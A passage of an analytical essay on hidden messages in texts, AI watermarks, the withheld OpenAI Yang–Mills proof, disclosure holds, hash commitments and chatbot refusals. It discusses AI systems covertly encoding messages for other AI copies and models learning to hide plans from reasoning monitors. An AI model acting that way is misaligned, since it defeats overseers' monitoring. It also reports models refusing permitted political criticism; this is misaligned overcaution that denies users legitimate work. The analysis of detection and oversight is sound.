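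For the flagged text, the fraction was 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. If the hiding method is perfect, the two chances are equal for every possible text, so the fraction is always 1. An analyst who put the chance of a message at 1 in 10,000 before reading the text should then keep the same estimate afterwards, however long she studies it.

If experts search a text for a coded message and find nothing, their failure is no evidence of guilt. Officials sometimes say it shows how skilful the enemy is, but the experts would also have found nothing in an innocent text. The failure doesn't clear the text either, so somebody who had good reasons for suspicion, such as an informer's tip, should be just as suspicious after the search.

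For the same reason, a rule requiring a publisher to prove that her text contains no hidden messages would permanently ban anything that officials chose to suspect. If messages could be hidden perfectly, no analysis of the text could provide that proof. The memo on the Guantánamo poems came close to imposing such a rule. If the government instead has to prove that a message exists, as American law generally requires of censors, it would need evidence from outside the text when the message is perfectly hidden.

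Real conspirators usually make mistakes, such as choosing odd phrases, writing letters that make no sense or telling a friend. Inspecting a text is therefore worthwhile because it will sometimes reveal a clumsy code, but it can't guarantee that the text contains no code.

### An AI sender and a machine reader

People can use language models to hide one text inside another. A separate worry is that an AI system might do this unasked, possibly for another AI system to read. So far, no government or developer has publicly said that it withheld an AI-generated text because it suspected a code. A few may have done so quietly, but the argument is still about something that might happen.

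In some ways an AI sender is easier to investigate than a human one. In the wartime crossword alarm, investigators could not work out how often the setter would have used the suspicious words by chance. With an AI-written puzzle, a developer could give the model the same request 1,000 times and count how often each suspicious word appeared. If "Omaha" appeared in 300 of the puzzles, the model would probably just be prone to using it. If it appeared only when the request mentioned a particular recipient, that would be a good reason to investigate further. The developer may also have records of what the model was working on when it wrote the text.

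Motive is harder to establish. Investigators can ask whether a human suspect has debts, grudges or friends in a terrorist group, but they have no comparable evidence about an AI system. They also can't assume that only its developer's intended purposes affect its output. They would have to rely on how the system has behaved in other tests, which requires the developer's cooperation.

Two human conspirators have to agree on a code, and their meeting or correspondence may leave evidence. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they might interpret some pattern in the same way without having communicated. An investigator who found no contact between them could not rule out a shared code. But every copy of the model would share that code, including thousands doing unrelated work, so its existence would be very weak evidence that any two copies were conspiring.

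A message is much easier to find when the machine meant to read it has no key. The litigant who hid instructions to AI tools in court filings needed programs he knew nothing about to understand them, so he had to write them in ordinary language. Any clerk with a similar program could have found them. The difficult case arises only with systems that share a convention nobody else knows.

Investigators can also experiment on a suspected machine reader, which they can't do with a spy. They could give the original text to one group of copies of the model, and a version with the same meaning in different words to another group. If 40 out of 100 copies tried to contact an outside server after reading the original, but only 2 out of 100 did after reading the reworded version, the original wording would have caused the difference. This would be strong evidence of harm even if the investigators never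 decoded a message. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the intended reader might be a model nobody thought to test, or one that a company trains on the text three years later.

### Watermarks are hidden signals too

The most common hidden signals in AI-generated text may soon be watermarks that European law encourages. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that text from future Claude models would be watermarked, and that readers would not be able to tell marked text from unmarked text. According to iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026), someone with the right key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote or processed a passage.

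Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reports that the company had signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, which commits signatories to mark AI-generated content. The marks apply worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that only eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement and media, can currently use the detector, although the company plans to make one more widely available.

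This hidden mark is separate from the visible label that the Act requires on some published text. An editor who has checked an AI-written article and takes responsibility for it can lawfully print it without the label, but the hidden mark remains in the wording.

A watermark in AI-generated text resembles the coded messages that officials fear. It has a sender, a secret key and a select group of recipients, some of them in law enforcement, and ordinary readers do not know it is there. It is harmless because it is meant to convey only where the text came from. A law against "hidden signals" would prohibit watermarking, which the EU asks developers to do, so any sensible rule has to address what a signal does.

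A reader without the key has to take Anthropic's word for this. If a company also encoded the customer's name in the text, a dissident who published it anonymously could be in danger. Nothing suggests that Anthropic does so. Outside auditors with access to the key could check, which would be a better remedy than banning the text.

Watermarks also make it harder to search for harmful messages. The program in the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of innocent texts. If a tenth of innocent texts carried a watermark, and the program mistook it for a coded message half the time, it would flag 5.9% of innocent texts. The chance that a flagged text contained a harmful message would then fall from 0.9% to about 0.15%. Developers could solve most of this problem by letting investigators check for known watermarks first. This check would still miss some watermarks, because they can be faint. Anthropic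 warns that one of its models, Sonnet 4.6, may not mark text reliably if the user changes certain settings.

### What evidence to require

Since the text alone can rarely prove that it carries a harmful message, a government that wants to stop its publication should have evidence from elsewhere. It should be able to identify a plausible sender and a recipient who could act on the message. It should have some reason to think that they share a key, a purpose that the message would serve, and a specific harm that would follow. The cases in this section look quite different when one checks them against these requirements:

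| | Sender and recipient | Shared key | Purpose | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters between Missouri prisons | Any two inmates | No evidence at the trial; gangs elsewhere used codes | Gang activity and escapes, in general | No example at Renz |
| Moussaoui's motions | Moussaoui; his unnamed "people" | None made public | He admitted wanting to send messages | Stated only in general terms |
| Guantánamo poems | Known detainees; nobody named | None made public | Assumed | None made public |
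| Claude's watermark | Anthropic; organisations with the detector | Yes | Showing where a text came from | None known |

None of the three restrictions would meet the standard. That is tolerable for the prison letters and for Moussaoui, because custody justifies a lower standard, but it also means that neither case supports a ban on publication by someone who is free. The restriction on the poems is the hardest to justify because, by the time Falkoff and his colleagues wanted to publish them, it affected American lawyers, a university press and its readers.

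Some restrictions would pass. Take the AI-written gardening column in which "Plant the beans on Thursday" gives the day of a meeting. Suppose that police arrest one conspirator two days before the column appears, and find a notebook that explains the sentence and a plan to sabotage a power station at the meeting. They have everything on the list, and the newspaper could remove the danger by cutting one sentence. (The police might well ask the editor to leave it in, so that they could attend the meeting themselves.)

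Good indirect evidence that a shared key exists, such as an informer's account or a record of earlier texts that the same people acted on, should be enough to satisfy the requirement of a shared key. For copies of one AI model, the experiment with reworded text could provide this evidence. If the government had to possess the key itself, the requirement would favour competent conspirators, who keep their keys secret, and the government would often be too late to prevent an attack.

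Velvalee Dickinson signed other people's names to her coded letters about dolls during the Second World War, so a censor who insisted on knowing who had written them would have let them through. Evidence that a hostile sender exists should be enough, even if investigators can't yet identify the sender. Even with these adjustments, the standard would miss some real messages. A government could avoid that only by suppressing many innocent texts, and it would still miss messages sent in other ways.

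Officials will often say that their evidence is too secret to disclose. A judge can examine it in private, but Brinkema's experience suggests that a judge alone may not be able to interpret it. A codebreaker from outside the agency, with a security clearance and instructions to argue for publication, could tell the judge whether the supposed code would also appear in innocent texts. *Procunier* required that someone other than the original censor hear a prisoner's complaint about a rejected letter, and a publisher should get at least that protection. Brinkema's ten-day rule is also worth copying, because it allowed publication if the government raised no objection.

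### Banning, rewording, summarising and delaying

Even with good evidence of a hidden message, a ban is not always the best response. The message can depend on the exact words of the text, their meaning or the time of publication, and a milder measure may be enough to disrupt it.

Rewording destroys a hidden message that depends on exact words, as long as the editor changes enough of them and doesn't know the code. It fails if the message is in the meaning. For example, if "Plant the beans on Thursday" is code for a meeting that day, an editor could change it to "Thursday is the day to sow your beans" and the conspirators would still know when to meet.

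A summary removes more, and might drop the sentence about beans. It also removes much of what readers wanted. If a forty-page report on water pumps is cut to two pages, residents can still learn that the pumps have a fault, but an engineer can't use the summary to repair them.

Delaying publication works against a coded message only if the recipient has to act on it soon. If a column is held until Friday, for example, conspirators who needed it for a meeting earlier that week will get it too late. A delay would not affect a recipient who can wait, such as an AI system trained on the text years later. Changing the words does not help either if the signal is the fact that a column appeared.

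Press releases and most computer code are easy to reword. With code, a programmer can rename the variables, delete the comments and run tests to check that the program still works. A mathematical proof is harder to reword, since a small change in wording can make a valid step invalid. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory is 1,147 pages long, and a physicist who rewrote five pages a day would need about 230 working days. If each rewritten page had a 1% chance of containing a new mistake, the new version would have eleven or twelve new mistakes on average, and its chance of having none would be about 1 in 100,000. Readers who found a gap in the argument would not know whether the AI system or the physicist was responsible.

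Another AI system could do the rewriting in minutes, and a computer could confirm that the new version was still valid if someone had put the proof into a machine-checkable form. That would remove most of the burden, but the second system might add a signal of its own. Claude's watermark is meant to identify text that Claude has processed as well as text it has written, so an editor who used a new Claude model to remove a hidden signal would probably add another.

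Most of a poem's value is in its exact wording. The Pentagon allowed the Guantánamo poems to be published only in English translation, so readers can learn that a man was in despair but can't tell whether he was a good poet. The restriction had some logic, since translation would destroy any code that depended on the Arabic words. But only linguists with security clearances could see the originals, and Falkoff told Lea that they had not translated with "poetry in mind". He thought the results could not do justice to the subtlety and cadence of what the detainees wrote.

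A government that ordered a publisher to print only an approved paraphrase would still be restraining the original, so it would need the evidence described above. The order would be easier to defend if it had an end date and if independent experts could search the original for a code in the meantime. If they found no code, that would be only weak evidence that there was none, but the government would still have to lift the order unless it had found better evidence elsewhere.

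## When developers withhold what their models write

A developer that dislikes its model's essay, or suspects it contains a coded message, can leave it unpublished without giving a reason. In the United States, a law requiring the developer to publish would itself raise a free-speech problem. The developer is less free in what it says about the unpublished text, because consumer and securities law prohibit it from misleading customers and investors about what its models have done.

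Beyond obeying the law, a developer's obligations to other people depend largely on what it has told them. If a company keeps a proof on its servers and tells nobody, readers are about as well off as if the model had never written it. Once the company announces the proof without publishing it, people begin to act on the announcement. A mathematician halfway through her own proof has to decide whether to finish it, and researchers whose papers assume the opposite result have to decide whether to go on. Readers have to decide whether to believe the result without being able to check the proof.

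In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain computing problems have no fast solution. Hundreds of papers rest on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. OpenAI published the disproof with the announcement, so researchers who had relied on the hypothesis could start looking for mistakes the same day. It treated another result in the same announcement very differently.

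### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But the predictions rely on approximations, and nobody had proved that the full theory is mathematically consistent. Such a proof is the first half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The second half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles.

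OpenAI says its model wrote a proof of the first half on 9 September 2026. The company then waited until 16 October for a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which described such manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding. Seven weeks earlier, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI had published a written proof and a Lean version together with its claim. With the October announcement it published neither, and it left the release of the physics material to a group of outside physicists.

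OpenAI had first approached David Gross, who won a Nobel prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and he recruited four others. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, describes one of them, Arthur Jaffe, as a major figure in making such theories rigorous, and another, Michael Douglas, as having followed this problem for twenty years. The blogger thinks OpenAI chose Gross mainly to win approval from someone physicists regard as a pillar of their field. That is a guess about motive, but choosing who checks a result does give a developer some influence over how people receive it.

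The group decided to keep the 1,147-page text until its members had checked it and written a decent explanation. Another outside group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose mathematicians OpenAI had consulted since September, called for immediate release. AGMAI had already surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and to release any significant results responsibly if they went ahead.

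In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They hoped to release it the following week and promised a full day's notice of any release. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published the Lean version, about a million lines of code. According to Mint, they still withheld the 1,147 pages of prose, which they did "not claim to fully understand", and nobody gave a reason.

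They released everything else on 25 November, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of. The text had been secret for 30 days after OpenAI announced the result, and 77 days after the model wrote it.

### The committee's case for a short hold

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues defended withholding such material for "a short, fixed period". Their main argument was that a computer check in Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to confirm that it is the theorem the company announced.

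For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Lean would accept a proof that 102 is such a sum, since 102 = 5 + 97. If a company announced this as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the code would run without an error, but the announcement would be false.

The committee found a much smaller gap of this kind. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it built on. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. A short delay would let readers get the proof together with an account of these faults.

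The committee's concern was realistic, because the Navier–Stokes proof had a similar problem. According to the Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version of that proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean version did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. But Hansen's team published this finding four weeks after OpenAI released both documents. Outsiders had therefore done much the same work as the committee, in about the same time, without a hold.

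The committee also compared its delay to that of the preprint server arXiv, whose moderators examine submissions for a few days before posting them. It argued that its questions were harder and needed more time. This is reasonable, but the committee's final step suggests a milder measure. Anyone can label a manuscript "unassessed" on the first day, and readers can then decide whether to wait for an assessment.

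More importantly, Douglas and colleagues conceded that the group applying a policy of delay should not be the group that sets it. They wanted physicists to debate the policy openly, preferably through a professional society, and promised not to delay anything else until that had happened.

The concession was right, and the arrangement with OpenAI shows why. Engadget reports that OpenAI would seek no academic credit for these results, and that members of the groups would get credit for the explanations they wrote. A group with sole access to a proof can write the first explanation without competition, so a longer hold benefits its members. Nothing suggests that the five physicists delayed for this reason. But they were deciding how long to keep their own advantage over other researchers, and few people can judge that well.

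The arrangement also made it hard to hold anyone responsible. OpenAI could point critics to the committee's decision, and the committee could reply that it had never asked for the claim it was handling. The physicists proposed a principle that they could apply to anyone, but other researchers who sent them work remained free to publish it whenever they liked. OpenAI could presumably have kept the same freedom.

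### Woit's objection

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected that secrecy protected a publicised claim from challenge. The committee had called checking the claim before distributing it a responsibility, but OpenAI had already distributed the claim through its announcement and the press coverage that followed. Only the evidence remained unpublished. One of Woit's readers, adapting the committee's comparison with arXiv, said it was as if moderators had posted the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withheld the papers themselves.

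Woit's best example is OpenAI's statement that the work included "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles. When he could finally see the material, he argued that it had nothing to do with the Standard Model because it contained no Higgs field, which that theory needs to give particles their mass. He also disputed that the main proof settled the first half of the Millennium problem, since the official statement excludes a weak form of existence. The committee disagreed with him about the proof, and Mint reported its judgment that the model had cleared the first hurdle.

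Specialists may argue about both points for years. Woit's complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on who is right, because nobody outside could begin the argument about the Standard Model until 25 November. For a month, newspaper readers saw a striking claim without any informed criticism of its details.

His objection is weaker for the period before an announcement. If OpenAI had said nothing until the committee finished, the same month of checking would have misled no one. The objection is stronger for the two weeks after 10 November, when the committee was withholding one explanation of the proof although anyone could already get another from a machine. Woit pointed out that, within hours of the release of the Lean version, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations.

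Woit has long criticised string theory, which Gross helped to found, and he wrote about the episode with some anger. Woit's *Getting Access* (2026) accused the group of keeping the proofs secret "for their own use". It also repeated reports that some academics at an invitation-only workshop would not discuss their ideas in front of people from AI companies, because they feared the companies would use better models to exploit those ideas. These reports are second-hand and should carry little weight by themselves. But AGMAI, which had no part in the quarrel, had also warned that companies' private models could create a "two-tier system" in mathematics. If scientists expect a company to withhold its work, they have a reason to withhold their own.

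### What a developer owes its rivals

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof had already made some mathematicians wary. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions or could see them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he was told that the model had not looked up user data, but he got no answer about training. He wrote that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work early.

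A finished proof can't settle this, because it could be correct whether or not the model had learned from a competitor's drafts. To answer Buckmaster, OpenAI would need to disclose something about its training data, or let an outsider inspect the records in confidence. A developer doesn't owe rivals its whole training set, but if it sells them a tool, reads or trains on what they type into it, and then competes with them, it seems to owe them a plain answer about whether it read their inputs, trained on them, or both.

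Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, was also among OpenAI's rivals on Yang–Mills. He and Ethan Sussman had posted unfinished work on the problem, while OpenAI kept its text secret, so only OpenAI could compare the two approaches. By its own timeline, OpenAI had its result before they posted their work, but in October they had no way to check this.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, three weeks before the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite approach and published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, grouped into 372 families of results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Many of the proofs, but not all, had Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without Lean versions could have errors, and promised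 to make corrections quickly and keep every earlier version public.

The errors appeared quickly. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint, which cites Retraction Watch. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of 722, or about 2.4%. The faulty share is probably higher, since nobody could have read most of the papers by then.

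A hold like the Yang–Mills one would not have been practical, although someone who favours holds could fairly say that OpenAI had published false mathematics and left strangers to correct it. If one expert needs a week for each manuscript, five experts would need 144 weeks, or nearly three years, to check them all. During that time, the correct papers would be withheld along with the three bad ones.

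A hold saves readers' time by catching errors before many people run into them. Suppose 50 people each spend ten hours on a typical manuscript, and 0.4% of manuscripts, roughly the share that OpenAI withdrew, are so wrong that reading them wastes that time. Immediate release would then waste an average of two hours of readers' time per manuscript, and a 40-hour expert check would take far more time than it saved. Now suppose that 1,000 people each spend 20 hours on a famous result that has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. The expected waste is 2,000 hours, so a few hundred hours of checking would be worthwhile. These figures are invented apart from the 0.4%, but they suggest why a developer might sensibly check a Yang–Mills proof and simply label an obscure one. They leave out the readers who find errors while reading, and a famous result would have many such readers.

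The large release also left out the model's failed attempts. If each of the 372 families answered one problem, the model produced nothing publishable on about nine-tenths of the 4,000 problems it received. A reader who sees only the successes can't tell how far to trust the model's next proof. AGMAI had asked companies to publish the prompts, the time taken and the computing cost behind each result. A list of failed attempts would be a natural addition, and it would take little effort to publish and contain nothing dangerous.

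### Reports of software flaws

Withholding is much easier to defend if a model has found a way to break software that people are using. The model's report is then an information hazard, because publishing it before the software's maker has fixed the flaw helps attackers more than anyone else. Security researchers have long handled such flaws through coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, set a deadline, and publish the details once a fix is available or the deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero popularized a 90-day deadline.

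The deadline protects users from the maker as well as from attackers. A company that knows a report will stay secret indefinitely can put off an expensive repair. Its customers, who don't know about the flaw, have no reason to switch the product off or buy another one.

AI systems can justify either a shorter or a longer deadline. A hold is useful only until attackers find the flaw themselves. If their chance of finding it on any given day is 0.1%, they have about a 9% chance of finding it within 90 days. If thousands of people can ask the same model the same question, the daily chance might be 1% and the 90-day chance about 60%, which is a reason for a shorter hold. But a model could also send 300 valid reports to a project run by two volunteers who together can repair two flaws a week. The repairs would take almost three years, so a 90-day deadline would expose most of the flaws before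 they were repaired. The developer could reduce this problem by sending the most serious reports first, or by paying for repairs.

Some flaws are in technology that has no single maker to repair it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect private data for decades. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces a report by Axios, notes that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. Cryptographers were still alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

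If OpenAI's staff follow their instruction to avoid problems of this kind, defenders learn nothing from its models. Banks and governments are now choosing encryption that they will rely on for many years, and a warning helps them most while the attack is still impractical. They may not need every detail, but they do need to know which standard is affected and roughly how much computing power an attacker would require. A developer that withheld that information would be failing the people most affected by its discovery.

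### Hidden reasoning text

Many AI systems write a long passage of reasoning before they answer a question. Developers often withhold this text from users or show them only a summary. According to Constantin, for example, OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning with the 722 manuscripts.

OpenAI explained its policy in September 2024, when it introduced o1, its first model of this type. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was trying to manipulate someone. For monitoring, the company wanted the model to reason freely, so it did not want to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. It was also unwilling to show users the reasoning without that training.

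These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Developers have a real interest in protecting their competitive advantage, since a rival could use distillation to train its own model on the reasoning, but this protection doesn't benefit readers. Monitoring is a better reason. If a developer punishes a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway. Users should therefore not expect polished reasoning, and raw reasoning could well include dangerous instructions that the model left out of its answer.

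That argument supports keeping raw reasoning from the general public, but not from outside inspectors, who would look for the same warning signs as the company's own staff and would have less to lose by reporting them.

How much readers lose when a developer withholds a model's reasoning depends on the answer the model gives. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it. But when a clinic uses an AI system to decide who sees a specialist first, the answer may be a single word. The reasoning may then be the only text a patient could challenge, even if it is an imperfect record of what produced the answer, so a developer that hides it owes her some other explanation.

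### Committing to a text without publishing it

A developer that has good reasons to keep a text secret can use a hash commitment to prove later that the text existed and that nobody has altered it. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The common function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the file, but no one knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint, or to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

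Here is how a developer might use one for the report on the city's water pumps:

1. On 1 March the developer computes the fingerprint of the forty-page report and posts the 64 characters on a public website that records the date.
2. It keeps the report private while engineers repair the pumps.
3. On 30 April it publishes the report.
4. A resident runs the published file through SHA-256 and compares the result with the string from 1 March.

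If the two strings match, the developer had this exact report on 1 March, because changing even a comma or removing a page since then would have produced a different string.

Short texts need one more precaution. If the secret is a verdict of either "safe" or "unsafe", an outsider can compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the verdict before computing the fingerprint. It then publishes those characters when it publishes the verdict.

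In the Yang–Mills case, the committee stated on 25 November that it was releasing OpenAI's material as it had received it. Readers could have confirmed this in seconds if a fingerprint had been published on 26 October. A fingerprint from 9 September would also have supported OpenAI's claim about when it had the proof.

A fingerprint would not have shown whether the proof was correct, because a false proof has one too. It also could not have shown that a machine wrote the text or resolved Buckmaster's question about training. A developer can even use fingerprints to deceive. If it doesn't know which of sixteen pumps is faulty, it can write sixteen reports, each blaming a different pump, post all the fingerprints under different names, and later publish only the report that turned out to be right. Readers should therefore ask how many fingerprints a developer has posted and whether it has published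 the text behind each one.

### Refusing to criticise governments

A developer can also keep a text from readers by building a model that declines to write it. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the social-media company Meta's content decisions, published a study of such refusals. The study tested 10 commercial models, including some from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, with seven requests for political criticism, such as writing a critical pamphlet, composing a limerick, and giving reasons to join a protest.

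For a user in Australia, the models as a group were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan, Chile and the United Kingdom than in countries that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. According to WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, which carries an Associated Press report, Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

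Thai law doesn't govern what an Australian in Brisbane may read about the Thai king. If she can't get a pamphlet about him from a chatbot, the developer has in effect extended Thailand's restriction abroad without any government request. She can still write the pamphlet herself or try another model, so she has lost much less than a Thai publisher who faces prison. But the effect could become serious if most people drafted their pamphlets with a few similar models.

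The board acknowledged it could not determine the causes. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed legal risks. Seven requests are also a small sample of political speech, and a combined result for ten models may hide large differences between them.

How a developer should respond depends on why its model avoids criticizing the Thai king. If the training data contains few critical texts because Thai law has suppressed them, the developer hasn't chosen to censor anything and needs better data. If the company told its model to avoid the subject so that it could keep selling in Thailand, it should have to defend that choice. If officials threatened the company, the complaint should be directed at them, as with any official pressure on firms. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking the model to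 criticize equally powerful people in countries with different laws but similar amounts of critical writing online.

In May, American university researchers published a related study in *Nature* that indirectly supports the explanation from training data. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that people do not generally consider it one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depended on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expected governments to try. The support is indirect because the study concerns a difference between languages, whereas the Oversight Board asked all its questions in English.

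The board wants developers to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for such effects before and after launching a product and trying to reduce them. Developers could easily start by running the same requests about fifty governments and publishing the refusal rates, so that users would at least know which subjects a model avoids.

### How to judge a developer's hold

A developer that wants to delay publishing a finished text should first give a reason that has a clear end point. "We are checking whether the theorem is the one we announced" applies only until the check is done, but "We want to release this responsibly" could justify delay indefinitely. Until 10 November, the Yang–Mills committee had a good reason to withhold the part of the work it was checking. After that, it withheld the prose proof without saying why, and critics understandably proposed their own explanations.

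The developer should also set an end date at the start. The *Freedman* safeguards require government censors to act within a short, specified time, and although they don't bind private companies, a company can adopt the same practice. If engineers find on day 59 of a 60-day hold that the pumps need another week, the developer can extend the hold, provided it announces the extension and the new reason. The right length depends on the harm. A hold of several weeks is much easier to justify for commands that stop a city's water than for a proof that would at worst waste mathematicians' time.

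Somebody independent should make the decision, or at least have the power to end the delay. Experts are not necessarily biased because a developer pays or appoints them, and the Yang–Mills committee did publish faults in OpenAI's work. But the committee was setting its own policy while AGMAI gave the opposite advice, and nobody had the authority to choose between them. A professional society could set a maximum delay for every company and leave the checking to whichever experts had time. For a software flaw, where a committee might take longer than the repair, a fixed public deadline can mostly replace an independent decision-maker.

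Finally, a developer should not publicise a claim while withholding the evidence for it. Warnings are an exception, because people can benefit from them without seeing the evidence. A company that tells a city to disconnect its pumps tonight, for example, has to reveal that a flaw exists. An announcement that a model has solved a famous problem mostly benefits the company, and readers lose nothing if they hear about it a month later. If OpenAI was worried about losing credit to a rival while it waited, it could have removed most of that risk on 26 October by posting a 64-character hash without a press release.
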